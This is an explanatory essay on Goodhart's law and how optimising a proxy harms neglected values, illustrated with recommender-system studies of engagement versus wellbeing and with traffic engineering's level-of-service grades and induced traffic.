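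There is some reason to expect today's state to be fairly balanced. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that organisations quickly make any change that improves one of their indicators without harming another, because nobody objects. The remaining changes are trade-offs, so pushing one indicator further has to harm something else. If a nail factory started with a random mould, shrinking it might well have made the nails both more numerous and more useful, but a factory that has already fixed its worst mistakes has fewer such gains left.

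This argument is less convincing for an input that nobody in the organisation defends, such as viewers' sleep at a video service. Viewers balance sleep against other things themselves, but imperfectly, and a service that has optimised watch time for ten years may already have upset that balance. A low level of sleep today could mean that the damage has already happened, in which case comparing the future with today will underestimate the damage.

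These results describe the long run and don't predict how quickly an optimiser reaches the final state. An organisation that updates its proxy or stops early may never reach it. Outside events can also keep an omitted attribute above its minimum. For example, a viewer may lose less sleep because her job forces her to go to bed on time.

### Counting everything with the wrong weights

A proxy that includes every attribute can still cause harm if it gives some of them too little weight. Suppose the feed maximises A + B + *w*(C + D), when the correct value of *w* is 1. With *w* = 0.1, it ends at roughly (7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7). The final value is 15.5, so a feed that started at 16 does harm. It breaks even at *w* = 1/7. With *w* = 0.5, the final value is 19.0, which recovers more than four fifths of the value lost by ignoring C and D.

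For this feed, a weight that is wrong by half does far better than no weight at all, because budgets based on squares penalise extremes. Keeping the last of the diversity uses very little of the budget, so even a small reward for it stops the optimiser from removing it all. If attributes traded at a constant rate, the optimiser would put everything into whichever one had the most weight per unit of budget, and a weight that was slightly too low could be as bad as zero.

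In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) find a condition under which a proxy can be catastrophic even though it depends on every attribute. They also give a simpler example, in which a system controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The proxy assigns the same values to the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1, so an optimiser will always choose the crash.

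Such a proxy is possible but not necessarily likely. To produce one, an engineer who estimated each value separately would have to make an enormous mistake about the one setting that matters most. The example still shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to safety. An optimiser picks the option ranked highest, so an error is more dangerous the further it lifts a bad option up the ranking.

### When the error is only noise

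An imperfect proxy can do little damage, however hard the system optimises it, when the proxy equals the goal plus unrelated noise and raising it doesn't require giving anything up. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a system that accepts only options whose proxy score is above a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. They prove that the expected value of the goal among the accepted options rises without limit if the noise in the proxy score is independent of the goal and has light enough tails, and if there is no upper limit to how good an option can be.

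The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. A normal distribution has light tails. With normal noise, an error of more than four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one of more than two, and an error of more than eight is about 50 billion times rarer than one of more than four. Extreme values become rare much more slowly in a distribution with a *heavy* tail, such as a power law, the standard example. In one typical power law, doubling the size of an error makes it only about 5.7 times rarer, however large it already is.

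*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that this difference can decide whether optimisation works. It considers a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with independent power-law error added. As the system becomes more selective, the expected value of the goal first rises, then falls until the selected options are on average no better than options picked at random.

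Comparing two kinds of option shows why. Good options have a goal value of 1, worthless options have a goal value of 0, and the system accepts anything with a proxy score above 2. A good option therefore needs an error of more than 1 to pass, and a worthless one needs an error of more than 2. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the good option is 7 times as likely to pass. With the power-law error just described, it is 5.7 times as likely. If the threshold rises to 10, the good option's advantage under normal noise grows to about 15,000 to 1, because an error above 10 is so much rarer than an error above 9. Under the power law, its advantage shrinks to 1.3 to 1, and at a threshold of 100 it is 1.03 to 1. Nearly every option that passes then has a huge error, and a good goal hardly improves its chances.

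Among the options that pass the threshold, higher proxy scores can go with worse options. When errors follow a power law, the larger the error an option needs to pass, the more it tends to overshoot. At a threshold of 10, good options that pass score 16 on average, while worthless ones score about 16.7.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective a system can safely be when the error has this kind of tail. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9 across all the options, selecting less than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A video service that picks a few videos from a hundred million is far more selective than any of these limits allow.

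However, the rule depends heavily on its assumptions, and it comes from a case in which the goal has a strict upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried giving the goal a power-law tail. When that tail was thinner than the error's, their example showed no strong effect until the system was selecting about one option in four million. When the goal had the thicker tail, the proxy became an excellent guide to the goal among the highest-scoring options. For instance, if a few videos change people's lives and no error in the proxy is as large as that benefit, the highest scores will mostly belong to those videos.

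If the error is independent of the goal, optimising reduces the expected goal at worst to the level of a random choice, even when the error has a heavy tail. That is still a loss for a service that previously chose well, but serious damage requires error that depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have errors with heavier tails. The most extreme scores then come increasingly from the worst options, and the expected goal falls without limit, even though the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. Watch time could have a mild form of this problem if the videos that hold people for hours longer than they are worth are mostly ones that people watch compulsively.

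Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also let the error depend on the goal. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, this dependence changes little, and pushing up the proxy still pushes up the goal. But in one example where large errors tend to go with low values of the goal, the expected goal falls faster when the errors have a lighter power-law tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter in one case, and to about a sixteenth in another with a lighter tail. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing which options have the large errors, as well as how thick the tail is.

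There is less evidence on how often real proxies have heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a system and its users can create them, and illustrate this by simulating a simple recommender. Each item is a point on a scale. The user has a fixed underlying taste, but she asks for an average of that taste and everything she has already seen. The designer chooses how far the system moves when she asks for a change, using a measure that underestimates how strongly past items influence her. Across 100,000 candidate settings, this measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal. Yet the setting that scored highest on the measure achieved only 986 on the goal, while another setting achieved 56,539.

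The simulation's scoring helps produce this result. A perfect match between the item and what the user wants earns 100,000 points in a single round, but an item that misses by 0.1 earns only about 100, so tiny differences between settings can lead to huge errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the example as compelling evidence about real systems.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, proxies that score a chatbot's replies by predicting how people would judge them. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. They caution that the errors are probably not independent of the goal, and that future models may differ. They also point out that a proxy with an upper limit avoids this failure. For example, a video service could count only the first hour of each session. This would keep a few very long sessions from dominating the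 ranking, although viewers could still lose sleep during that hour.

### A checklist

Four questions about each neglected variable, taken together, give a rough prediction:

1. Does it share a resource with the proxy? The test is whether less of this input would make more of the proxy possible. Sleep and viewing share the hours of the evening. At a junction with traffic lights, drivers and pedestrians share the seconds in each cycle. If nothing is shared, Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect the input to fall.

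2. Are the weights unbalanced? An input that the objective omits has a weight of zero, and one that it includes can still have far too little. What matters is how much people would lose from slightly less of the input *at its present level*, compared with what they would gain from whatever replaces it. Someone who sleeps nine hours may lose little by giving up twenty minutes, but the same twenty minutes can matter a lot to someone who sleeps five.

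3. Does it have room to fall? An input that is already at its floor can't get worse, and a high floor limits the damage. A rule that guarantees pedestrians a minimum crossing time is a floor of this kind. The comparison to make is between today and a world in which every omitted input is at its floor and the proxy is at its maximum.

4. Does the proxy have heavy-tailed error? A sample of the highest-scoring options, checked against something independent such as a survey, can reveal whether a few of them owe enormous scores to something other than merit. If those options also tend to be bad for people, the danger is much greater.

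An input that draws on the same resource as the proxy, has too little weight and could still fall a long way should be among the first to test, even if the proxy contains no random error. On the video service, sleep is one such input for anyone who is not already short of it. If only the last question raises concern, optimisation is more likely to waste effort than to cause damage, unless the options with extreme scores are harmful.

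The answers predict the direction of the change better than its timing. In the four-attribute feed, the turning point is easy to calculate because the total budget and the value of every attribute are known. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can find this point in advance for general-purpose AI systems, and they conclude that such systems need a fixed limit on optimisation. A video service or a road department has a narrower task and can at least measure what happens to people as it optimises harder.

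## Testing for damage in recommender systems

Researchers have three main ways to test whether a recommender system, such as a social media feed, damages something its objective omits. They can rank the same items under two objectives and compare the results. They can ask users afterwards what they thought of the items. Or they can take the system away from a randomly chosen group and see how those people fare.

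Comparing two rankings drawn from the same items isolates the effect of the objective, but it doesn't show how the difference affects people. A survey measures what people think of the items they have seen, but someone who is glad she watched a video might still have been better off sleeping. Removing the system can show how it affects people's lives, including the effect of whatever they do instead. But if people sleep better without a video app, the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking, the autoplay or just having the app had been keeping them up.

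In the earlier example of two videos, a survey would reveal that viewers approve of B more than of A, but only an experiment could show whether a feed full of videos like A makes them go to bed later.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Logs and surveys can disagree because people don't always do what they want to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this could lead a service to make its users worse off even if its only aim was to make them happy.

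In this model, each user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to continue.

Four quantities determine what happens:

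- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could have done with the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*.

A visit has two phases. Until the reflective self has had enough, the user views 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. She then keeps going for as long as the impulsive self wants one more item. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W* because she gets nothing from it. So

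expected items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected net benefit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

For example, let *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, and suppose the service makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness, *p* | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
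|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness increases, visits get longer while the user's benefit falls to zero, and then the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, whatever the particular numbers, engagement peaks exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero if only moreishness changes.

Longer visits can also mean that the user is better off. Suppose moreishness stays at zero, but better content holds the user's real interest for longer, so that *q* rises from 0.9 to about 0.923. She again views 13 items per visit, but her net benefit is now 6.5 instead of 2. A service that measures only the increase from 10 items per visit to 13 can't tell which change caused it.

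Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so the two changes often come together. If the value of each item is 1.5 + 0.4*p*, the user's benefit rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when she views 11 items per visit, then falls to zero at 18.6 items, where engagement is highest. A service that pushes beyond 11 items is over-optimising, although session length keeps rising past that point.

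The claim that maximum engagement leaves people with no benefit probably shouldn't be taken literally. It assumes that all users are of one type. In a mixed population, some people would quit much earlier than others, which would give the service a reason not to push engagement that far. The model also assumes that people correctly predict how much they will get out of a visit. Someone who always expects to stop after ten minutes could keep opening the app long after it had started to make her worse off.

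In the model, the reflective self also decides whether to open the app, so the number of visits may provide information that time spent does not. If the user's alternatives vary from day to day, she will open the app less often as the benefit of a visit falls. Visits that become longer but less frequent are therefore a warning sign.

### When a mild preference counts as much as a strong one

Engagement can be misleading even if users have no self-control problems. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar's *On the Perils of Optimizing the Measurable* summarises the model behind *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, which recommends starting with a mixture of popular and niche content. In this model everyone mildly likes popular items, while most people dislike niche items and a few love them. The service can't at first identify the users who love niche items. On each visit it shows two items, and the user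 picks one of them or does something else, depending partly on her mood. Engagement is the number of times she picks an item, and utility is the total value of her choices to her.

The first theorem is that if the niche audience is small enough, always showing everyone popular items gives the highest possible engagement. Putting a niche item in one of the two slots makes most people slightly more likely to leave without choosing anything. The few who love it will choose something more often, but they probably would have chosen a popular item anyway. The second theorem is that starting with a mixture of popular and niche items and adapting to what each user picks comes close to the best possible result on both engagement and utility, provided the service gives enough weight to the future.

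A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. A popular item is worth 1 to everyone, while a niche item is worth 99 to one user in a hundred and −1 to the rest. Each user visits 50 times. Under the model's rule for how people choose, a service that always shows two popular items gets about 42.2 choices per user. Another service shows one item of each kind on the first five visits, then two of whichever kind the user prefers, and gets about 41.9. Its engagement is less than 1% lower, but the average user's total utility over the 50 visits is half as high again, at 140 instead of 93.

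All of that gain goes to one user in a hundred. The other 99 are about 2% worse off because they sit through the early niche items. The model also assumes that members of a smaller niche audience love the niche items more, which keeps the average gain large even when very few people benefit. The size of the gain on a real service therefore depends on whether such people exist, which the theorems can't show.

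The two models need different tests. If a feed tempts people to watch too much, a survey the next morning should pick up regret. The same survey may not detect that a feed is too bland, because people rarely regret watching a decent popular video and don't know what they missed. To test for blandness, the service has to show some people a wider range of items and see what they choose.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

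*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of ranking tweets by surveying users. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed each person both sets of tweets in random order and asked them about each tweet.

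The chronological list matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. A difference between the two lists suggests that the algorithm has an effect beyond people's choices about whom to follow.

The table gives the difference between the engagement-based tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome usually varies. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

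| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

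These results are unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The audit is good evidence that Twitter's algorithm selected much angrier political tweets, and that people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading its selection. But the effects on readers were mostly small, and happiness rose as well as anger.

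The last two rows show how a single overall rating can hide a problem. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. But they liked the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues note that in Twitter's randomised experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking, so time spent did not reveal this dissatisfaction.

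The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. They reported their feelings immediately after reading each tweet, and those feelings may fade. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and others (2023) that changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. On the other hand, writers may learn to produce whatever the algorithm rewards. Their angrier tweets would then appear in the chronological list too, so comparing the two lists would underestimate the harm.

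Milli and colleagues also built a third list for each person, from the ten tweets (out of about twenty) that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, and they made readers happier. But the list was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the algorithm's selection did, and about as much towards the other side. Stated preference is also a proxy for welfare, and here it left out contact with opposing views.

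The damage seems avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell a great deal and people didn't see more from their own side than before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them, so a real service might do better or worse.

### Feeds that people choose deliberately

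In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young American adults to build an ideal news feed from 15 Facebook posts. They then compared each feed with a ranking of the same posts by total engagement, using an overlap measure that gives most weight to the top of the list. The participants' feeds overlapped less with the engagement ranking than randomly generated feeds did, by 0.67 standard deviations. Participants therefore tended to place the most popular posts low or leave them out, rather than simply ignore popularity.

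The study's design makes this striking result hard to generalise. Participants chose posts for one of three fictional people, such as a young conservative, rather than for themselves. Unlike a real feed, the comparison feed wasn't personalised. The researchers also deliberately included posts from unreliable and highly partisan sources, which gave participants plenty of popular material to reject.

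The researchers interviewed only people who had already shown a gap between what they said and what they did. In a preliminary survey, participants had one minute to react to eight posts, and then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted more of. People qualified if they reacted to a low-quality post and later gave one coin or none to that type of post. This criterion was easy to meet, since an equal split would give each post only 1.25 coins, and just four people did not qualify. The study is better evidence of what young adults think a news feed should contain than of how far their own feeds fall short.

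In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used real feeds and a much larger sample of 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They asked users about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. The values in posts from accounts that users followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own values. But when the algorithm chose among those posts, the values it promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

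That relationship is weak and differs by party. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans. Ranking by engagement therefore doesn't seem to inevitably conflict with users' values.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that arguments are part of the explanation. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and the ones Democrats replied to went slightly against their values. According to code that Twitter released in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore get more posts that she disagrees with, and argue with those too. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on correlations, and the data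 on individual behaviour contain only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a weaker mismatch. When people ranked their feeds by values they chose, the order of posts was unrelated to the order in their engagement feeds. None of these mismatches is a harm in itself, because a person may be better informed, or at least no worse off, for reading posts whose values she doesn't share.

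### Taking the feed away, or changing it

To find out whether a feed affects people's lives, researchers have to change the feed for some users. The most drastic change is to have a random group stop using social media altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues cite such experiments by Tromholt (2016) and by Allcott and colleagues (2022). People who gave up social media didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier.

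This is evidence against treating time spent as a measure of welfare. If people benefited from every minute, losing those minutes should have made them feel worse. The two-selves model can explain why someone might lose nothing, since a user at the point of maximum engagement gets no net benefit from her visits. But it can't easily explain why anyone would become happier, because if the visits were making her worse off, her reflective self should already have stayed away. Habit could explain it, or people may misjudge how much they get from the app.

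These experiments don't show that ranking by engagement is to blame. A person who quits Facebook loses her friends' messages and party invitations along with the feed, and might have been happier still with the messages and a better feed. Her friends stay on Facebook. If everyone left together, they might find other ways to keep in touch, so the effect of one person quitting may differ from the effect of a whole society quitting. Participants also know they have quit, which could influence how they answer questions about their mood.

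Another difficulty is that any one app probably changes well-being only a little on average, because so many other things affect it, and small effects require large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 400 people in each group, and for an effect of 0.05 they need about 6,300. An experiment with 500 people in each group could therefore easily miss a loss in well-being that would matter a great deal across a hundred million users.

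Other experiments leave people on the platform and change only the ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes one such experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 US Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second showed them in chronological order, and the third gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly.

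The engagement-based feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, so these differences are effects of the ranking. But people's own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

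After the election, people with the less toxic feed also enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based one. If this result holds elsewhere, ranking by engagement can leave users less satisfied without making them engage more. Northwestern University cautions that Bluesky's users lean left and that the experiment lasted only two months. The researchers also built their own engagement-based feed to imitate those of X and Meta, so the commercial versions might perform better.

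*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment on X in 2023. Switching people from a chronological feed to X's algorithm increased their engagement and moved their political opinions in a conservative direction. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effects, so the result may depend on the platform. The change in opinion is also hard to score, because whether a reader regards it as damage will probably depend on her own politics, and an experiment can't show whether the people who changed their minds are better off.

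Removing harmful content can reduce how much people use a platform. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) reports a field experiment in which people who saw fewer toxic posts spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day. A combined index of engagement across Facebook, Twitter and YouTube fell by 0.054 standard deviations, which is very small. Users made up for part of the lost time on other networks, such as Reddit. This complicates any estimate of the benefit to users, since someone who leaves Facebook earlier in the evening may not go to bed any earlier.

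Taken at face value, the experiments show that ranking affects what people see and some of what they believe. They provide much less evidence about well-being. Enjoying Bluesky more is good, but it doesn't show that people sleep better or have happier lives.

### The case for engagement

There are good reasons to trust what people do over what they say. Economists have traditionally favoured revealed preferences, partly because survey answers may not predict behaviour. Services also have far more data on behaviour than on opinions. And a recommender that predicts behaviour well can save people a lot of searching.

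Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much this matters at Netflix. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million US users, who had about 7,000 films and series to choose from. They then used the model to predict what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender:

| Replacement | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
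| Random recommendations | −16% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| The type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |

These are predictions, since Netflix didn't switch off its recommender. But the researchers checked the model against an experiment that randomly made some categories of titles more or less prominent. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened.

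The researchers also examined why people who are recommended a title are more likely to watch it than average users who aren't. About 51% of the difference arises because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already inclined to watch them. Another 42% arises because the recommendation has a bigger effect on those people than on others. Only 7% comes from the boost that any title would get from being on anyone's screen. This makes it hard to argue that Netflix gets people to watch titles simply by displaying them prominently.

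The results also limit how widely the theory of Besbes and colleagues applies. In their model, always recommending popular items can maximise engagement, but at Netflix it would reduce both engagement and the variety of what people watch. Netflix already knows a lot about its subscribers' tastes, and targeting most helps titles with a fairly large but specific audience. A service like this faces less of a trade-off between engagement and variety than a new service with few niche users might.

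The strongest argument for engagement is that people pay for Netflix every month and can cancel. Zielnicki and colleagues cite research in which engagement and variety correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and with retention, or how many subscribers stay. Even if people watch another episode on impulse, they can reflect when deciding whether to keep paying. A recommender that raised viewing by making people miserable would presumably lose some of them.

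But the researchers, nearly all of whom worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, decline to make precise claims about the value to users. They note that better retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but that the amount depends on how recommendations influence choices, which their model doesn't specify. For example, the 42% could mean that Netflix is good at finding titles people will be glad they watched or titles they can't stop watching, since both would look the same in the data.

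Netflix also doesn't charge per title, so its data don't show how much a viewer values one film over another. Economists can use an online shop's prices to estimate *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and what she paid. Someone who would have paid $300 for a lamp and gets it for $200 has a surplus of $100. If better recommendations lead her to a lamp she likes more at the same price, her surplus rises even though the shop's revenue doesn't.

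Zielnicki and colleagues cite work by Donnelly and colleagues (2024) on Wayfair, an online furniture shop, as one of eight studies in which recommendations increased consumption compared with a non-personalised alternative. Personalisation has an especially plausible benefit in a shop like this, because people usually think before they buy a sofa and would otherwise have to search through thousands. But consumer surplus relies on revealed preference, so it values an impulse purchase that the buyer later regrets at the full amount she was willing to pay at the time.

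Some companies already combine behaviour data with survey answers. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking can improve retention. A company that wants to keep its users for years may therefore have a commercial reason to ask them what they want. But retention only reflects losses that people notice and blame on the service, and they may not connect lost sleep to it.

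## Testing for damage in street design

Evidence about streets comes mainly from comparing places that already differ, which makes it harder to tell what caused what. A road department can't try a new junction layout on a random group of users and change it back if they fare badly, as a video service can with its feed, because everyone who passes through gets the same layout and it stays in place for decades.

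The behaviour metric here is *level of service*, a grade from A to F for how little a road or junction delays drivers.

### How a junction gets its grade

The grade first appeared in 1965, in the second edition of the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference for calculating how much traffic a road can carry. The original definition, quoted in Heltzel's thesis on the grade's history, *Level of Service* (2025), covers safety, comfort and operating cost as well as speed. But engineers needed something they could count. For junctions with traffic lights, the Highway Research Board's *Subject Index to Highway Capacity Manual 1965* lists a measure called the load factor. The City of Los Angeles' *Signalized Intersection Capacity Data* describes it as the share of the peak hour's green lights that traffic uses fully. If cars keep passing through for the whole of 12 out of 40 green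 lights, the load factor is 0.3.

Later editions replaced the load factor with *control delay*, the extra travel time that the signal causes, averaged over all vehicles. Safety was part of the definition, but it has never been part of this calculation. The 2010 edition sets these thresholds for junctions with signals:

| Grade | Average delay per vehicle |
|---|---|
| A | Up to 10 seconds |
| B | 10 to 20 |
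| C | 20 to 35 |
| D | 35 to 55 |
| E | 55 to 80 |
| F | Over 80 |

According to the County of Monterey's summary of the method, a junction also gets an F if more vehicles arrive than it can handle, whatever the delay.

Engineers usually grade traffic at the busiest part of the day. If 1,800 vehicles pass in the peak hour and 500 of them come in the busiest 15 minutes, they analyse the junction as if 2,000 vehicles an hour were arriving. They also grade the traffic they forecast for future years. *Performance Measures*, part of the design guide from NACTO, an association of city transport officials, describes assessments that look 20 to 30 years ahead. Missouri typically uses a 20-year forecast, according to *Traffic Capacity Level of Service* (2025), the National Academies' review of practice in different states. Florida and New York aim for at least a D in urban areas and a C in rural ones,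 while Missouri accepts an E on urban roads at peak times.

Suppose a junction has a delay of 45 seconds today, which is a D. If traffic grows by 1% a year, it will be 22% heavier in 20 years, and the predicted delay may well exceed 55 seconds. The junction then fails a target of D because of a delay that is only forecast. Engineers try to restore the grade by, for example, retiming the signals, adding a turn lane or widening the road. In Illinois, if ordinary improvements would still leave an E or F in the forecast year, the state may build an interchange, where one road passes over the other. Maryland makes developers deal with the problem when their buildings would push a junction below D.

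### One junction, from E to C

At a hypothetical junction, the average delay in the busiest 15 minutes is 60 seconds, which is level of service E. The city adds a turn lane to each approach, and the delay falls to 30 seconds, which is level C. Each new lane is 12 feet wide, so a 60-foot street becomes 72 feet wide. At 3.5 feet per second, a common assumption about walking speed, a pedestrian takes about 3.4 seconds longer to cross.

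She may also wait longer at the kerb. Suppose she can start crossing only during a 7-second window in each signal cycle, and she arrives at a random moment. If the cycle lasts *C* seconds, her average wait is

(*C* − 7)² / 2*C*

If engineers lengthen the signal cycle from 90 to 120 seconds to give the turn lanes their own green arrows, a pedestrian's average wait rises from 38 seconds to 53.

The grade would still be a C if pedestrians waited twice as long, if cars injured more of them, if traffic noise kept people in nearby flats awake, or if half the people who used to walk had stopped.

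Waiting time alone is a weak argument against the new lanes. In the busiest 15 minutes, the 500 drivers save a total of 250 minutes. If 50 people cross on foot in that time, they lose a total of about 15 minutes, so a department that counted everyone's time equally would still build the lanes. Only losses other than time could change that decision. NACTO makes a related point, that a street where people lose little time isn't necessarily a good street.

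One kind of damage is injury. Pedestrians at this junction are in the road for 20% longer, but the cars' speed may matter more. If the busiest 15 minutes come once each weekday, they make up less than 1% of the week. For most of the remaining time, the junction has room to spare and drivers can go faster. A car has 78% more kinetic energy at 40 miles per hour than at 30, and its driver has less time to react. Heltzel argues that the pursuit of high grades in built-up areas has helped to produce the wide, fast and dangerous roads common in American suburbs. His evidence is a history of federal policy and a case study of one highway in Florida. This makes the argument plausible, but a city can't use it to predict how many injuries a particular turn lane will cause.

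The city's own records are unlikely to show whether widening a junction increases pedestrian injuries, because injuries at any one junction are rare. Suppose a typical junction has one pedestrian injury every two years, and widening raises the rate by 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would have to follow about 290 widened junctions and 290 similar unwidened ones for three years. They would also need to account for departments not choosing which junctions to widen at random.

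Even a study of that size could miss the harm if people responded to the danger by avoiding the junction. Injuries might then fall because fewer people were crossing, and the wider junction would look safer. To detect this, the department has to count pedestrians as well as injuries, starting before it builds anything.

A person who stops walking may also make the grade worse. If she now drives to a shop across the road, she moves from any pedestrian count to the car count. Her car adds to the delay, which strengthens the case for another lane.

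### New traffic on new lanes

Extra road space attracts extra driving, which researchers call *induced traffic*. They usually express it as an elasticity, the percentage increase in driving for each 1% increase in road space. At an elasticity of 0.5, 10% more road space leads to about 5% more driving. At an elasticity of 1, traffic grows in proportion to road space, so each lane ends up as full as before.

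A simple comparison of cities can't establish this number, because governments build roads where they expect traffic to grow, or sometimes to help a declining area. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, used old maps to get around this problem. They studied 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003, and predicted how much interstate highway each would have from a 1947 highway plan, the railways of 1898, and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. Modern highways often follow these routes. But a railway company in 1898 could hardly have anticipated how much people would drive a century later, so the part of the road network that its tracks predict shouldn't depend on recent demand for driving.

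Their preferred estimate of the elasticity is 1.03, with an error range of about 0.8 to 1.25. The estimate falls to 0.75 when they use only the explorers' routes. Methods that don't rely on old maps gave 0.86 and 1.00. These results agree quite well, given how different the methods are.

The extra driving came from residents who drove more, people who moved to areas with more roads, and lorries, whose mileage rose by 10–20% for every 10% increase in interstates. Little of it came from other roads in the same area. Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that more buses reduced driving, which fits the idea that other drivers replace those who leave a busy road.

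For other major urban roads, which are more like the junction in the example, they estimated elasticities of 0.66 to 0.90 after allowing for differences between cities. Those figures are less reliable, because the old maps don't predict where such roads are. Earlier studies of smaller areas generally found 0.3 to 0.7. *Exploring the Induced Travel Effects from Minor Arterials, Auxiliary Lanes, and Interchanges* (Volker, Kim and Hernandez Rios, 2025) describes the evidence as particularly strong for major roads such as interstates.

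Experts still disagree about how far to apply these averages. *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited* (Manville, 2024) reports on a panel of eight that met in California. The academics mostly accepted an elasticity of 1 for freeways, while the practitioners doubted that one number could describe every project. Manville sides with the academics on ordinary lanes. He accepts that individual roads will differ from the average, but argues that critics need a specific reason to think the average is wrong and a better estimate. Caltrans, California's transport department, uses 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways. In May 2026 it was planning more research on how the effect varies between projects.

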